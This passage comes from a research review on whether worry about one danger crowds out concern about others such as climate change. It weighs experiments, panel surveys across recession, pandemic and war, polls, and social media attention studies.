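The clearest experimental evidence for crowding out is about support for policies. In April 2020, Bostrom, Böhm and colleagues randomly assigned American internet users to answer ten questions about either the coronavirus or climate change (*Credible Threat*, 2020). At the end, 800 of them ticked which of six kinds of publicly funded research they supported. Three dealt with pandemics (vaccines, tests and treatments) and three with the climate (renewable energy, removing carbon from the air and reflecting sunlight).

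| Average number of policies supported | After questions about the coronavirus | After questions about climate change |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic research (out of 3) | 1.72 | 1.45 |
| Climate research (out of 3) | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Total | 2.33 | 2.45 |

After the coronavirus questions, 64% supported none of the climate research, compared with 41% after the climate questions. Total support was nearly the same in both groups, as we would expect if it came from a fixed pool.

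But there was no neutral group, the equivalent of a history of doors, so the climate questions may have raised support for climate research without the coronavirus questions lowering it. People who tick boxes at the end of a survey may also choose two or three and stop, which would keep the total steady whatever they were worried about. And because the question was about spending tax money, it measured priorities more than worry. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the answers may reflect an awareness that public money is limited.

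They also found that people who supported more pandemic research tended to support more climate research (a correlation of 0.41, after allowing for political orientation). This is consistent with the experimental result, because people who favour public research in general could still tick fewer climate boxes after ten questions about a virus than they otherwise would. For the same reason, the negative correlation among the Argentine farmers is weak evidence of what happened in any one farmer's mind.

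By contrast, another experiment suggests that worry about one danger can increase worry about others. On March 5, 2020, before the United States had any lockdowns, Fetzer, Hensel and colleagues (2020), in *Coronavirus Perceptions and Economic Anxiety*, gave 915 Americans one of two comparisons based on the same official estimate of the virus's death rate. Some learned that the rate was 20 times higher than that of flu, and others that it was 5 times lower than that of SARS. Those who heard the comparison with flu were more worried about the American economy and about their own finances, by 0.16 standard deviations in each case. In a second part of the experiment, some participants learned that an infected person passes the virus to about two others, far fewer than most had thought, and their worry about their own finances fell by 0.09 standard deviations.

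So worry about the virus and worry about money went up and down together. But Fetzer and colleagues had asked about the effects of the coronavirus on the economy, and a deadlier virus would do more economic damage. People could have reached their answers by reasoning, without fear spreading from one subject to the other. The result does show that crowding out is unlikely when one danger causes the other.

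Ekinci and Van Lange also describe a 2021 experiment by Fanghella and colleagues, in which people read about good, bad or neutral consequences of the pandemic. The texts changed what people expected to happen to the economy and the environment, but not how willing they were to help others.

### How small an effect these experiments could detect

When an experiment finds no effect, the effect may be absent or merely too small for the sample. Researchers usually aim for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of a given size. By that standard, the smallest effects these experiments could reliably detect, in standard deviations, were roughly as follows:

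| Experiment | People | Smallest reliably detectable difference | What happened to the other concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hansen and colleagues | 14, each rated twice | 0.8 (of the change in ratings) | Worry about politics fell by 0.5 points out of 10 |
| Ekinci and Van Lange, climate | 402 | 0.28 | Donations +0.02, intentions +0.09 |
| Ekinci and Van Lange, refugees | 400 | 0.28 | Donations +0.06, intentions −0.07 |
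| Bostrom and colleagues | 800 | 0.20 | Support for climate research −0.4, with no neutral group |
| Fetzer and colleagues | 915 | 0.19 | Worry about the economy +0.16 |

For comparison, the share of Americans calling climate change very serious fell from 47% to 35%, a drop Weber attributed to the financial crisis. If concern follows a bell curve, that is a fall of about 0.3 standard deviations, which Ekinci and Van Lange could just about have detected. But a few minutes' reading is a much weaker cause than a recession, so we should expect its effects to be smaller.

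Their results set a rough upper limit on crowding out. The pandemic text raised anxiety by about 0.4 standard deviations in the first experiment and nearly 0.6 in the second. The confidence intervals allow for falls in donations or intentions of up to about 0.2 and 0.3 standard deviations, respectively. If willingness to act falls in step with worry, a crowding-out rate much above 0.5 is unlikely in either experiment, but both could easily have missed a rate of 0.2. If willingness to act depends only loosely on worry, they could have missed even a large fall in worry.

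A better experiment would include a neutral group and ask people to rate their worry about several unrelated dangers, both right after reading and some weeks later. It would need about 3,100 people to detect a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between two groups. An online survey could recruit that many, as Hoes and Gilardi (2025) recruited more than 10,000 for their experiments on AI.

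## Surveys before and after recession, pandemic and war

Polling firms sometimes question people shortly before a recession, pandemic or war begins and again afterwards. Researchers can then treat the event as a natural experiment to see how it affects people's other worries, because the event's cause is unrelated to those worries. For example, British opinions about the climate did not cause COVID-19, so if those opinions changed soon after it arrived, the pandemic is a plausible reason.

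When surveys taken before and after a crisis differ, something else that happened between them could have caused the change. Beiser-McGrath (2022), in *COVID-19 led to a decline in climate and environmental concern*, made this comparison with British data and acknowledged that it assumes no other cause arose at the same time. That assumption becomes less plausible as the gap between the surveys grows.

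Most polls interview new people each time, whereas a panel interviews the same people again. Panels measure change more precisely because a person's answer is usually closer to their own answer a year earlier than to other people's answers. If the correlation between people's first and second answers is 0.75, a panel of 1,000 measures the average change as precisely as two separate samples of 4,000 each.

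A panel also rules out the possibility that the average moved because different kinds of people answered. In a Norwegian survey of worry about climate change, people who answered in January 2020 but not a year later had been less worried (3.43 on a scale from 1 to 5) than those who answered both times (3.51). Losing them would have raised the average by about 0.03 points even if nobody had changed their mind, and the change under study was only 0.09 points.

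Most usefully, a panel survey shows whose views changed, which surveys of two separate samples can't do. If worry about the climate falls because worry about a virus rises, it should fall most among the people who came to fear the virus most.

### The recession of 2008

Concern about climate change fell in the United States after the financial crisis, and researchers still disagree about why. Matthew Kahn and Matthew Kotchen blamed the economy in a 2011 paper that compared American states. Where unemployment rose more, people searched the web less for "global warming" and became less likely to say it was happening. In California, people in counties with rising unemployment were less likely to name the environment as the most important policy issue.

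Scruggs and Benegal (2012), in *Declining public concern about climate change*, reached a similar conclusion by comparing countries. Between April 2008 and September 2009, concern fell as much in Europe as in the United States. Explanations based on American politics have difficulty accounting for the European decline, since members of the US Congress have little influence on public opinion in Europe.

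The polling firm GlobeScan, which tracked opinion in 14 countries, found instead that climate concern kept rising as the recession hit and fell sharply only later. It thought the likely causes were the Copenhagen climate summit of December 2009, which many people saw as a failure, and "Climategate", the publication of climate scientists' stolen emails a month earlier. Neither event can explain a fall that had happened by September 2009, though both may explain why concern kept falling.

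In the same polling, concern about the climate fell in rich Western countries but held steady or rose in Brazil, Russia, India and China. This roughly fits the economic explanation, because China and India kept growing, although Russia had a deep recession. But in some countries, including the United States, worry about other environmental problems rose while worry about the climate fell. If money troubles had been using up people's capacity for worry, we would expect both to fall.

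The main evidence against the economic explanation comes from a panel of 1,043 Americans whom Matto Mildenberger and Anthony Leiserowitz (2017) studied using surveys from October 2008 and 2011. *Policy Update*, published by NCEL, an association of American state legislators, summarises the results. People whose local economies had declined were no more likely than others to stop believing in climate change or supporting climate policies. But changes in people's beliefs tracked changes in how their representative in Congress voted on environmental bills, which suggests that voters were taking cues from politicians.

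This is better evidence than a comparison of separate polls, but it has weaknesses. The first survey was in October 2008, when the recession was ten months old and the investment bank Lehman Brothers had failed, so some of the effect may have come earlier. Changes in opinion could also have caused the link with voting records, since voters who are turning against climate policy tend to elect representatives who oppose it, and many districts changed hands in the 2010 election.

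A harder problem is that the panel compared people whom the recession hit hard with people it hit less. If months of alarming news made everyone worry about the economy, whether or not they had lost a job, concern about the climate might have fallen by the same amount in every town, and a comparison between towns would miss it. *Economic Conditions and Public Opinion on Climate Change* argues along these lines that attitudes have followed the business cycle through several recessions since the 1970s, while people's own income and employment have mattered much less.

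That would reconcile the panel with the national polls, but an effect that is the same everywhere is very hard to tell apart from anything else that happened to the whole country. Such an effect also doesn't explain why Kahn and Kotchen found a difference between states, or why *The impact of unemployment and economic risk perceptions on attitudes towards anthropogenic climate change* (Benegal, 2018) found that higher local unemployment went with more climate denial. In Benegal's study, exposure to economic risk made denial more likely among both Democrats and Republicans, which party cues would not obviously do.

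Party cues explain the longer trend better than the recession does. Republicans have become much more sceptical of climate science since the 1990s, through good and bad years for the economy. Merkley and Stecula (2020), in *Party Cues in the News*, attribute this to a backlash against Democratic leaders, so people may respond to the politicians they dislike as well as to those they support. Probably the recession caused some of the dip in 2008 and 2009, and politics caused most of the lasting division between the parties.

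Even if the recession was the main cause, people need not have run out of worry. Much of this research measured whether people believed climate change was happening, not their attention, worry or priorities. *Economic Conditions and Public Opinion on Climate Change* suggests that people who want the government to put the economy first adjust their other opinions to match, for example by deciding that climate change is less serious than they had thought. If so, people changed their priorities first and then lowered their concern to justify the change.

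### The pandemic in Britain and Norway

COVID-19 was a better test, because it arrived suddenly and several panels were already running. Evensen and colleagues surveyed their British panel on April 8–12, 2019, and again on June 16–30, 2020, after about three months of lockdown. People rated the seriousness of climate change in four ways, and three of the ratings did not change significantly. The fourth, how serious it was for "you and your family", fell by 0.10 points on a five-point scale, or about 0.09 standard deviations.

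Belief in climate change strengthened slightly. Agreement that it "is really happening" rose by 0.07 points, and agreement that claims about human influence "are exaggerated" fell by 0.13. Both changes were less than a tenth of a standard deviation.

In June 2020 the researchers also asked which of the two dangers was the "bigger threat to the future". For the United Kingdom, 43% chose COVID-19 and 42% climate change, while for the world the figures were 33% and 55%. The figures for climate change are strikingly high for a lockdown, but the wording of the question probably raised them. A pandemic is usually over within a few years, and Yeager and colleagues had already found that many more people name the environment when asked about the future.

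Evensen and colleagues considered whether the school climate strikes, Extinction Rebellion protests and Australian wildfires in the 14 months between their surveys had raised concern while the pandemic lowered it, so that the two effects cancelled out. They thought this unlikely, partly because only about 3% of the panel had taken part in the strikes or had a family member who did. Ratings also changed no more among people who had heard about these events than among people who had not. But such events can affect people who never join a march, and the panel data can't show what would have happened without COVID-19.

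Gregersen, Doran and colleagues (2022), in *Did concern about COVID-19 drain from a 'finite pool of worry'*, measured worry itself, whereas the British ratings were about seriousness and belief. They asked people in Norway, "How worried are you about climate change?" in January 2020, before the virus had been detected there, and again in January 2021. Answers ran from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely). Among the 7,998 people who answered both times, worry fell by a small but statistically significant amount. When people who answered only once are included, the average fell from 3.48 to 3.39, or about 0.08 standard deviations.

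The researchers then tested whether the virus was responsible. In January 2021 they asked 2,065 of the panel members whether they worried that they or someone in their family would catch the coronavirus. Climate worry had not fallen more among the people most afraid of infection, though it should have if fear of the virus had displaced it. With a sample of that size, the researchers would probably have detected even a correlation of about 0.06.

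People who worried more about infection were also slightly more worried about the climate in January 2021 (correlations of about 0.2), probably because some people are more prone to worry in general. Comparing each person's answers with their own earlier ones removes much of the effect of that tendency, and this comparison showed no link between infection worry and changes in climate worry. The pattern by age also suggests that worry about the virus didn't displace worry about the climate. Climate worry fell significantly only among people born before 1980, although younger people were about as worried about the virus as most older ones.

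This is the best test from the pandemic of the finite pool of worry, because it followed individuals and included direct questions about worry. But Norway had few deaths and its people were not very afraid of infection, so they may still have had plenty of room for other worries. The study also had no questions about jobs or money, which may have troubled people more than the virus did.

A more frightening event may have a larger effect. Gregersen and colleagues cite research by Kazuya Nakayachi and colleagues on Japan after the 2011 earthquake and the nuclear accident that followed. Anxiety about nuclear accidents rose, while anxiety fell about global warming and even about hazards as unrelated as chemical food additives. The finite pool of worry predicts this pattern, and so does the idea that people judge dangers by comparison, since food additives may seem trivial to someone who has just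 watched a reactor building explode.

The dip in Norway, whatever its cause, did not last. By late 2021, more than half of the same survey's participants said they were worried or very worried about climate change, according to the University of Bergen's *We Have Never Been More Worried About the Climate* (2022). The January 2020 baseline may also have been unusually high, since it came a few months after the largest climate strikes and during the Australian fires.

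Evidence from the rest of Europe is broader but weaker. Stefkovics, Ágoston and colleagues (2024) used two large surveys covering 28 countries in *Climate change worry in the times of the COVID-19 pandemic*. Concern about the climate rose strongly between 2016 and 2021, including a slight rise between 2020 and 2021, and it rose most where it had been low. People who feared COVID-19 more also worried more about the climate. *Fear of COVID-19 reinforces climate change beliefs* (2022) found the same link in a survey from autumn 2020, more consistently among people with less education.

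The evidence does not support the word "reinforces" in that title. Both papers compare more fearful people with less fearful ones, and the Norwegian panel found the same positive correlation without any sign that fear of the virus had raised worry about the climate. The slight rise in the average between 2020 and 2021 is more informative, because it makes a large crowding-out effect unlikely in most of these countries, unless something else was raising concern at the same time.

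### Why two British panels disagree

Beiser-McGrath reached the opposite conclusion from Evensen and colleagues, using a different British panel, the British Election Study. It surveyed its members in November 2019 and again in June 2020, the same month as the other panel's second survey. About 30,000 people answered one of the main questions each time. Differences in what the two panels asked and when they asked it partly explain the conflicting results.

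| Panel | Dates | What people answered | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evensen and colleagues | April 2019 to June 2020 | How serious climate change is (four ratings on a five-point scale) | Three unchanged, one down 0.10 |
| Beiser-McGrath | November 2019 to June 2020 | Whether the environment or economic growth should have priority (0 to 10) | Down 0.26 towards growth |
| Beiser-McGrath | November 2019 to June 2020 | The most important issue | Share naming climate or the environment down 0.8 percentage points |

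The Election Study's two questions made people choose between the environment and other concerns. One asked whether "protecting the environment should have priority even if that reduces economic growth", or the reverse. The other let people choose only one issue as the most important. People could therefore have put jobs first without thinking climate change any less serious.

The differences between groups support this reading. People who had not been worried about their living costs before the pandemic, but were very worried by June, moved strongly towards growth. People who had kept their jobs also moved that way, whereas those who were unemployed at both times moved towards the environment. Beiser-McGrath thinks people were protecting what they could lose. So the economy, rather than fear of the virus, seems to have displaced the environment, and the shift looks more like a change in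 priorities than a loss of worry.

The starting dates matter too. Evensen and colleagues finished their first survey three days before Extinction Rebellion began blocking roads in central London. Parliament declared a climate emergency a few weeks later, and large school strikes followed in September. Concern about the climate had probably risen by November 2019. If it then fell back by June 2020, a panel that started in April would show little change and one that started in November would show a decline, and both would be correct. The November survey also took place just before a general election, when people may think about national issues differently.

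The two results are also closer in size than the papers' titles suggest. The 0.26-point fall in the Election Study is 2.6% of the scale's range, and the one seriousness rating that fell in the other panel fell by 2.5% of its range. The share of people naming climate or the environment as the most important issue fell by less than one percentage point. That fall was mostly among people on the left, but few people on the right had named either to begin with.

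Beiser-McGrath suggests that earlier panels found no effect because ordinary recessions are too mild, and that a big enough shock does lower support for climate action. That may be true, but Mildenberger and Leiserowitz studied the worst American recession since the 1930s. They also asked people to rate the priority of global warming separately from issues such as education and health care, so nobody had to choose between the climate and the economy. The form of the question may explain the difference in results just as well as the size of the shock.

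### The war in Ukraine

A survey covered all 27 members of the European Union in January 2022, the month before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and again that autumn. *Climate Change Worry before and during the Russo-Ukrainian War* (Stefkovics, 2025) found that fear of climate change rose in 19 countries between the two waves, stayed about the same in eight and fell in none.

Fear of climate change did not fall in any country surveyed after war began on Europe's border, which a strong form of the finite pool of worry can't easily explain. But the war may not have caused the rise, because by the autumn wave people had other recent reasons to fear climate change. Since the January wave, Europe had gone through its hottest summer recorded until then, with severe drought, and fuel prices had soared.

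Comparing countries helps a little, because the heat and the fuel prices affected most of the continent, while the war was much closer to some countries than to others. Fear of climate change rose slightly less in the countries nearer the fighting. Stefkovics thinks this is because they faced a greater risk from the war. That would be a small crowding-out effect within a general rise. However, the heat and drought were worst in western and southern Europe, so the countries nearer the war also had less reason to become more afraid of climate change.

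The main evidence on people living through the war is still Błaszczyk and Dyczek's survey of Ukrainians, published in November 2025. They surveyed Ukrainians only once, so they could not have measured an increase in concern about climate change. *Finding Hope in a Time of Crisis*, by Re.Climate, a Canadian group that advises on climate communication, overstates the survey's findings when it says that this concern "actually increased after the conflict began".

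Re.Climate also notes that Błaszczyk and Dyczek looked at polls in Germany, where climate concern has grown since the invasion. This is a change over time, but it could have the same causes as the rise across the European Union. By contrast, Ogunbode and colleagues cite research in which worry about climate change fell during armed conflict. None of this research questioned the same people before and after a war reached them, so we can't say much about how war affects other worries.

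### Falling concern since 2022

More recent polls have led to headlines about the world losing interest in climate change. The polls are easy to confuse because they all seem to report "concern", but respondents answered different kinds of question.

| Poll | Kind of question | Result for climate change |
|---|---|---|
| Ipsos for the Forest Stewardship Council, 2025 | Ranking (choose three concerns) | 31% chose it, down 6.5 to 10 points since 2022 in five European countries |
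| GlobeScan, 2025 | Rating ("very serious" or not) | Down since 2024 in 31 of 33 countries and territories |
| World Risk Poll, 2025 | Rating (how serious a threat) | 49% "very serious" in high-income countries, down 5 points since 2019, but a new high worldwide |

The Ipsos poll looks most like crowding out. Ipsos questioned 40,000 people in 50 countries for the Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber. Clean Energy Wire's *War, health and economic hardship top global concerns, climate slips* reports that 52% named war among their top three concerns and 31% named climate change. Climate change lost ground in five European countries (France, Denmark, the United Kingdom, Spain and Germany) and gained ground in Japan and Brazil.

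The European figures are good evidence that climate change has lost priority to other dangers. Because they come from a ranking question, they can't show that people are "claiming to worry less about climate change", as Clean Energy Wire puts it. They also don't show which danger took its place, and war is not the only candidate. Economic hardship topped the list in 2022, already 12 points ahead of climate change. In the countries that Ipsos surveyed both times, the gap between climate change and the top concern had grown to 16 points by 2025.

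The share of people calling climate change very serious in GlobeScan's surveys fell everywhere except Japan and France, according to Eco-Business' *The perceived seriousness of climate change is declining amid competing priorities*. The question format can't explain the fall, because people could call every problem very serious. GlobeScan's chief executive, Chris Coulter, suggested that politicians and business leaders were talking less about climate change, that people were getting used to it, and that the war in Gaza, inequality and the cost of living may have drawn attention away from it, particularly in richer countries.

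Only the last of these is crowding out, and it fits the figures poorly. Some of the largest falls were in Indonesia, Hong Kong and Vietnam. In Vietnam, people rated the effect of the rising cost of living only one percentage point above that of climate change, whereas in Australia the gap was nearly 30 points. If the cost of living were crowding out concern about the climate, we would expect the largest falls where this gap was widest. The timing is also a problem, because neither the war in Gaza nor inflation was a new shock between 2024 and 2025. The war began in 2023, and inflation in most rich countries had peaked by then.

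Crowding out could still have happened indirectly. If politicians stopped talking about the climate because wars and prices took up their time, the public may have concluded from their silence that the problem was less serious. Competition for leaders' attention would then have lowered voters' concern, even if voters had no limit on how much they could worry. But Coulter also pointed to the reversal of climate policy in the United States. If leaders went quiet because their politics changed, other dangers explain little of their silence.

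The World Risk Poll gives the longest comparison. In Gallup's *Wealthy Nations Don't See Their Own Climate Anxiety* (2026), 49% of adults in high-income countries expected climate change to threaten their country very seriously within 20 years. The figure had never been below half before. The share who saw no threat had risen from 13% to 15%. Worldwide, however, 75% saw at least a somewhat serious threat, the most since the poll began in 2019.

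Concern grew in many poorer countries that war and inflation have hit at least as hard as rich ones, though these pressures might still explain the fall in rich countries. Some of the worldwide growth in concern probably came from people forming an opinion for the first time, since the share who gave no answer fell from 18% to 11%. These new opinions can raise the share who are concerned without reducing anyone's capacity for other worries, and they may hide some crowding out among people who already had an opinion.

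All three polls question new people each time, so they can't show whether the same people became more worried about war or prices and less worried about the climate. A fall of five points in six years could have many causes, including party politics. For now, competition between dangers is a reasonable explanation for much of the European decline in the Ipsos poll, and one of several possible causes of the falls in the ratings.

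People in rich countries may also think concern has collapsed when it has only dipped. Gallup found that 49% of them called climate change a very serious threat, but only 20% thought most others in their country would say the same.

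## News and social media during the pandemic

The British and Norwegian panels measured how people felt about climate change during the pandemic, not how much attention they gave it. News archives and social media posts record attention day by day but are a poor guide to feelings. To distinguish a finite pool of attention from a finite pool of worry, researchers need both kinds of evidence from the same places and months.

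From December 2019 to August 2020, Sisco and colleagues gathered about 17.6 million tweets and 82,000 news articles in six cities in the United States, Italy and China, along with daily counts of COVID-19 cases. They also had about 20,000 survey responses, 15,000 from surveys repeated over the same months and 5,000 from a representative sample of Americans in April 2020. The surveys measured people's attention to each threat separately from their worry about it.

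They then used regressions to estimate how attention to older threats and worry about them changed as COVID-19 rose. Attention to climate change and terrorism fell, while attention to economic problems and unemployment rose. Worry about climate change did not fall, and Sisco and colleagues got the same result from a large American sample that they followed over time.

Their 2020 poster reported that worry about both climate change and terrorism had risen with COVID-19 cases, and concluded that "worry begets worry". The published paper concludes more cautiously that there is "limited evidence" for a finite pool of worry. The poster's best evidence is that when a person became more worried about COVID-19, their worry about climate change tended to rise too. But a passing mood could raise both worries in surveys taken close together without affecting answers a year later, which may be why the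 Norwegian panel found no such link.

Worry might also spread because people see two dangers as related. For example, someone who thinks the pandemic shows what happens when governments ignore scientists may worry more about the climate. Sisco and colleagues found that seeing the two as related explained only part of the link between worry about the pandemic and worry about the climate, because the link remained among people who saw them as equally related. General anxiety, or some other shared cause that the surveys did not measure, may explain the rest.

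The study's main weakness is that it starts in the winter of 2019–20, when attention to climate change was unusually high because of a United Nations conference in Madrid and the Australian bushfires. Attention would probably have fallen by spring even without the pandemic. We might have expected worry to fade after the fires too, which makes the result for worry more impressive.

### Why attention to the economy rose

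During the pandemic, attention to climate change fell but attention to unemployment rose, so the crowding-out rate was positive for climate change and negative for unemployment. If every older danger had to share a fixed total of attention, both should have fallen. But the pandemic put people out of work, so there was more bad economic news to follow. A story about a restaurant laying off its staff in a lockdown is about both the virus and unemployment, so attention to one can grow without reducing attention to the other.

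Climate activists tried to connect climate change to the pandemic as well. Rauchfleisch, Siegen and Vogler (2021), in *How COVID-19 Displaced Climate Change*, studied 34 Swiss news outlets and nearly 300,000 Swiss Twitter users. In 2020, 11% of the climate tweets mentioned COVID-19, some with hashtags such as #climatestrikeonline, but only 0.5% of the COVID-19 tweets mentioned climate change. The researchers concluded that the connection ran mostly in one direction, but both percentages describe the same 16,000 or so tweets, and they differ because Swiss users posted about 22 times as much about COVID-19 as about the climate. Connecting an older danger to a new one seems to do much less to keep attention on the older danger when people have to argue for the connection than when they can see it in their pay.

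A conflict in 2026 allowed a closer test. Kalashi, Badie-Modiri and colleagues (2026), in *Competing for a Finite Pool of Attention in Social Media*, followed users of the social network Bluesky before and after the conflict between Iran, the United States and Israel broke out on February 28. They measured attention by what people reposted. Among 849,032 users who were active throughout the study, the average share of reposts on each subject changed as follows between the three months before the outbreak and the three months after it:

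| Subject of reposts | Change in share (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Iran, the United States and Israel | +2.18 |
| Israel and Palestine | +0.30 |
| Russia and Ukraine | −0.08 |
| Other politics | −3.90 |
| Not political | +1.50 |

Some subject had to lose share to the new Iran conflict, but Israel and Palestine, the conflict most similar to it, gained share after losing 0.54 points over the previous three months. With changes in other subjects held constant, a user who added one repost about Israel and Palestine also tended to add about two about Iran. Nearly half of the people whose conflict reposts had been mostly about Ukraine switched to reposting mostly about Iran. Those who had focused on Israel and Palestine were less likely to switch.

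Attention to other politics fell by more than attention to the new conflict rose, so something else was probably drawing people away from other politics too. The study also included only one closely related conflict, Israel and Palestine, which may have gained attention because of its own news. Still, together with the pandemic results, the study suggests that a new danger takes attention mainly from subjects that have little to do with it.

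### How far attention to climate change fell

Rauchfleisch and colleagues used coverage up to January 2020 to model how much attention climate change would have received without the pandemic. Compared with that prediction, Swiss outlets published 60 fewer climate articles a day and Swiss users posted 534 fewer climate tweets.

The fall on Facebook was even steeper. *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change* (Spisak, State and colleagues, 2022) looked at all the links that Americans shared there. On a typical day before late March 2020, 0.25% of the links mentioned climate change or global warming, but over the next four and a half months only 0.05% did. The number of climate links also fell, so the share did not drop just because people shared more links about COVID-19.

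In *COVID-19, climate change, and the finite pool of worry*, Smirnov and Hsieh (2022) counted about 8 million tweets mentioning "climate change" in 2019, 5.6 million in 2020 and 5.3 million in 2021. Peach's *Climate Attention on Twitter*, which used a much smaller set of tweets, found a partial recovery in 2021, with an average of 1,237 a day compared with 1,429 in 2019. The three busiest days so far were also in 2021.

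| Study | What it counted | Comparison | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spisak and colleagues | Climate links as a share of all Facebook links | Before and after late March 2020 | −80% |
| Rauchfleisch and colleagues | Swiss climate tweets | February to October 2020 with the model | −55% |
| Rauchfleisch and colleagues | Swiss climate articles | February to October 2020 with the model | −46% |
| Smirnov and Hsieh | Tweets mentioning "climate change" | 2020 with 2019 | −30% |
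| Smirnov and Hsieh | Tweets mentioning "climate change" | 2021 with 2019 | −34% |
| Peach | Climate tweets | 2021 with 2019 | −13% |

Like the comparison of web searches, all of these measure change from the time of the 2019 climate protests, so they probably exaggerate the effect of COVID-19. The Swiss model has the same problem because its baseline runs from April 2019 to January 2020.

Even if the estimates are taken at face value, only a small part of the attention that COVID-19 received came from climate change. For each Swiss article about COVID-19, outlets published about 0.09 fewer about the climate, and for each tweet about COVID-19, there were about 0.05 fewer climate tweets. Climate change was a small subject to begin with, so even this small shift took away nearly half its coverage. If the outlets' total output held steady, about a third of their articles after January 2020 mentioned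 COVID-19. If those articles had displaced every other subject in equal proportion, climate change would have lost about a third of its coverage, so it lost somewhat more than its share.

Some of the fall happened because the pandemic stopped many of the planned events that give climate change much of its publicity, not because attention is limited. According to the University of Hamburg's account of climate tweets in 2020, the usual December peak was missing because the annual UN climate conference was postponed to the following year. Attention came back when the climate made news. Americans shared many more climate links in the autumn of 2020, during record wildfires and drought, although the pandemic was still spreading. The increase was largest in the West, where the fires were.

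### Less fear in climate tweets

Smirnov and Hsieh found that people posted fewer climate tweets on days with more COVID-19 cases and deaths, and they took their results as support for a finite pool of worry. According to Dunaief's interview with Smirnov in *D. None of the Above*, every 1,000 additional new cases in the United States was associated with about 40 fewer climate tweets that day. At that rate, a day with 100,000 new cases would have about 4,000 fewer climate tweets. The average in 2019 was about 22,000 a day.

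The researchers' university announced the findings under the headline *Study Shows Pandemic Led to Less Public Concern About Climate Change* (2022). But the number of climate tweets measures attention rather than worry, and a finite pool of attention would also explain why it fell. The evidence for a finite pool of worry therefore depends on a second result, that climate tweets contained less fear and anger when COVID-19 cases and deaths were high.

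*Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets during COVID-19* (2025) reports a larger test, with nearly 24 million tweets from 2018 to 2022. Fear, anxiety and other negative emotions in climate tweets again declined during COVID-19 surges, even after controlling for climate news, hurricanes, wildfires and the 2020 American election. The link was strongest in 2020 and weakened in each of the next two years.

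The study scored emotion with three word lists. LIWC has a category for anxiety, with words such as "worried" and "afraid", and a program calculates the percentage of a text's words that fall in it. NRC links words to emotions, including fear and anger. VADER gives words positive or negative scores, adjusts for features such as "not" and exclamation marks, and combines the scores into a single number between −1 and 1. Researchers can average the scores of all the tweets posted on a given day.

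The choice of word list can affect the results. When van Eck, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025) studied which climate tweets attracted likes and shares, their results differed between VADER and two other programs. Using three lists makes it less likely that the fall in fear is a quirk of one of them. But all three score words, which don't always show what the writer feels. "I'm terrified about the climate" and "climate alarmists want you terrified" both contain a fearful word, but only the first expresses the writer's own fear.

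A more serious problem is that the mix of people posting may have changed. Suppose activists post 400 climate tweets a day, half of which contain fearful words, and other people post 600, a tenth of which do. Fearful words then appear in 26% of the 1,000 tweets. If the activists' marches are cancelled and they post only 100, the share falls to 16% of 700 tweets, although nobody has become less afraid.

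There is some evidence that the mix of people discussing climate change shifted during the pandemic. In Switzerland, protest hashtags were at the centre of the climate discussion in 2019 but at its edges in 2020. The hashtag for declaring a climate emergency lost its central position, while the one for renewable energy kept it. But researchers at the University of Hamburg found that the most active climate accounts in 2020 still belonged to nonprofit organisations and individual activists, so the mix may have changed less than the hashtags suggest. A count of posts alone would not show such a change. Kalashi and colleagues found that on Bluesky, some of the growth in attention to the Iran conflict came from people who had rarely reposted about any war.

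The subject of the tweets may have changed too. Lockdowns cut traffic and emissions, and a tweet celebrating clean air will score as less fearful than one about a bushfire. When Dunaief asked whether lower emissions might have reduced concern, Smirnov compared them to a crash diet, which does nothing for long-term health. That is a good reason to stay worried, but the good news may still have made people's tweets more cheerful.

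Tweets about COVID-19 offer a way to check whether emotional tone tracks worry. If worry had moved from the climate to the virus, these tweets should have become more fearful as the pandemic grew, but they became less fearful. *Global Sentiments Surrounding the COVID-19 Pandemic on Twitter*, an analysis of 20 million tweets, found that fear was the dominant emotion in late January 2020 but dominated fewer than 30% of tweets by early April, when much of the world was in lockdown. *Negative Perception of the COVID-19 Pandemic Is Dropping* reports that negative words also became rarer as American deaths soared at the end of 2020, and suggests that people had become numb to the deaths. That may be true of late 2020, but it is hard to believe that people were less afraid of the virus in April than in January, so the emotional tone of tweets is probably a poor measure of worry.

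### Worrying without posting

Spisak and colleagues would trust behaviour more than surveys, because people may exaggerate their concern about climate change to look good. But if people exaggerate by the same amount each time, the change between two surveys will still be accurate. Exaggeration could hide a fall in concern only if people gave the approved answer whatever they felt, and the small declines that surveys detected during the pandemic suggest that most people don't.

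The survey and social media results are also compatible, even if everyone answered the surveys honestly. In Britain, the share of tweets containing the word "climate" fell by more than half, from 0.145% in the year before March 2020 to 0.064% in the six months after, while a panel survey found little change in concern. People can stop posting about a danger and still be just as worried when asked. Differences between Twitter users and other people don't fully explain the gap, since Sisco and colleagues also measured attention in their surveys.

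The pandemic is therefore good evidence that people have a limited pool of attention, at least for unrelated dangers, but little evidence that they have a limited pool of worry. Worry might still fall gradually if a danger stays out of the news. In experiments described by CU Boulder (2020), people saw something as a greater threat after directing their attention to it just a few times, for a few seconds each. But attention to climate change did not stay low for long enough to test this. *How global crises compete for our attention* (Repke, Callaghan and colleagues, 2024), an analysis of 13.5 million tweets cited by Kalashi and colleagues, found that attention to the climate recovered towards its earlier level.

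## Competition for space in the news and on government agendas

An American network newscast in the early 1990s had about 22 minutes for news, enough for 12 to 15 stories, and the front page of *The New York Times* usually had room for seven or eight. An editor who added a long report on a war had to cut something else. Legislatures have similar limits, because a committee can hold only so many hearings in a session and a whole chamber usually debates one bill at a time. Worry has no such fixed limit. In Ekinci and Van Lange's experiments, reading about COVID-19 made people more anxious overall.

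We should therefore expect more crowding out in institutions than in people's feelings. But the stories that are dropped may not be about other dangers. If coverage of a war takes five minutes from sport and celebrity news, the crowding-out rate is 0, because it counts only what other dangers lose.

### How problems win and lose attention

In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle", in which public interest in a problem rises and falls in five stages:

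1. Conditions are bad, but only some experts and interest groups are alarmed.
2. A dramatic event, such as the American riots of 1965 to 1967, alarms the public, and people are confident that they can solve the problem.
3. People realise how much a solution would cost and who would have to make sacrifices.
4. Interest declines as people become discouraged or bored.
5. The problem gets only occasional attention, although agencies and programmes that began while interest was high keep working on it.

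In Downs's account, crowding out happens in the fourth stage, when a newer problem has usually reached the second stage and seems more exciting. People were already losing interest in the older problem, so the new one only speeds up the decline. This makes it harder to interpret a fall in attention that follows a new danger, since some of it may be due to boredom.

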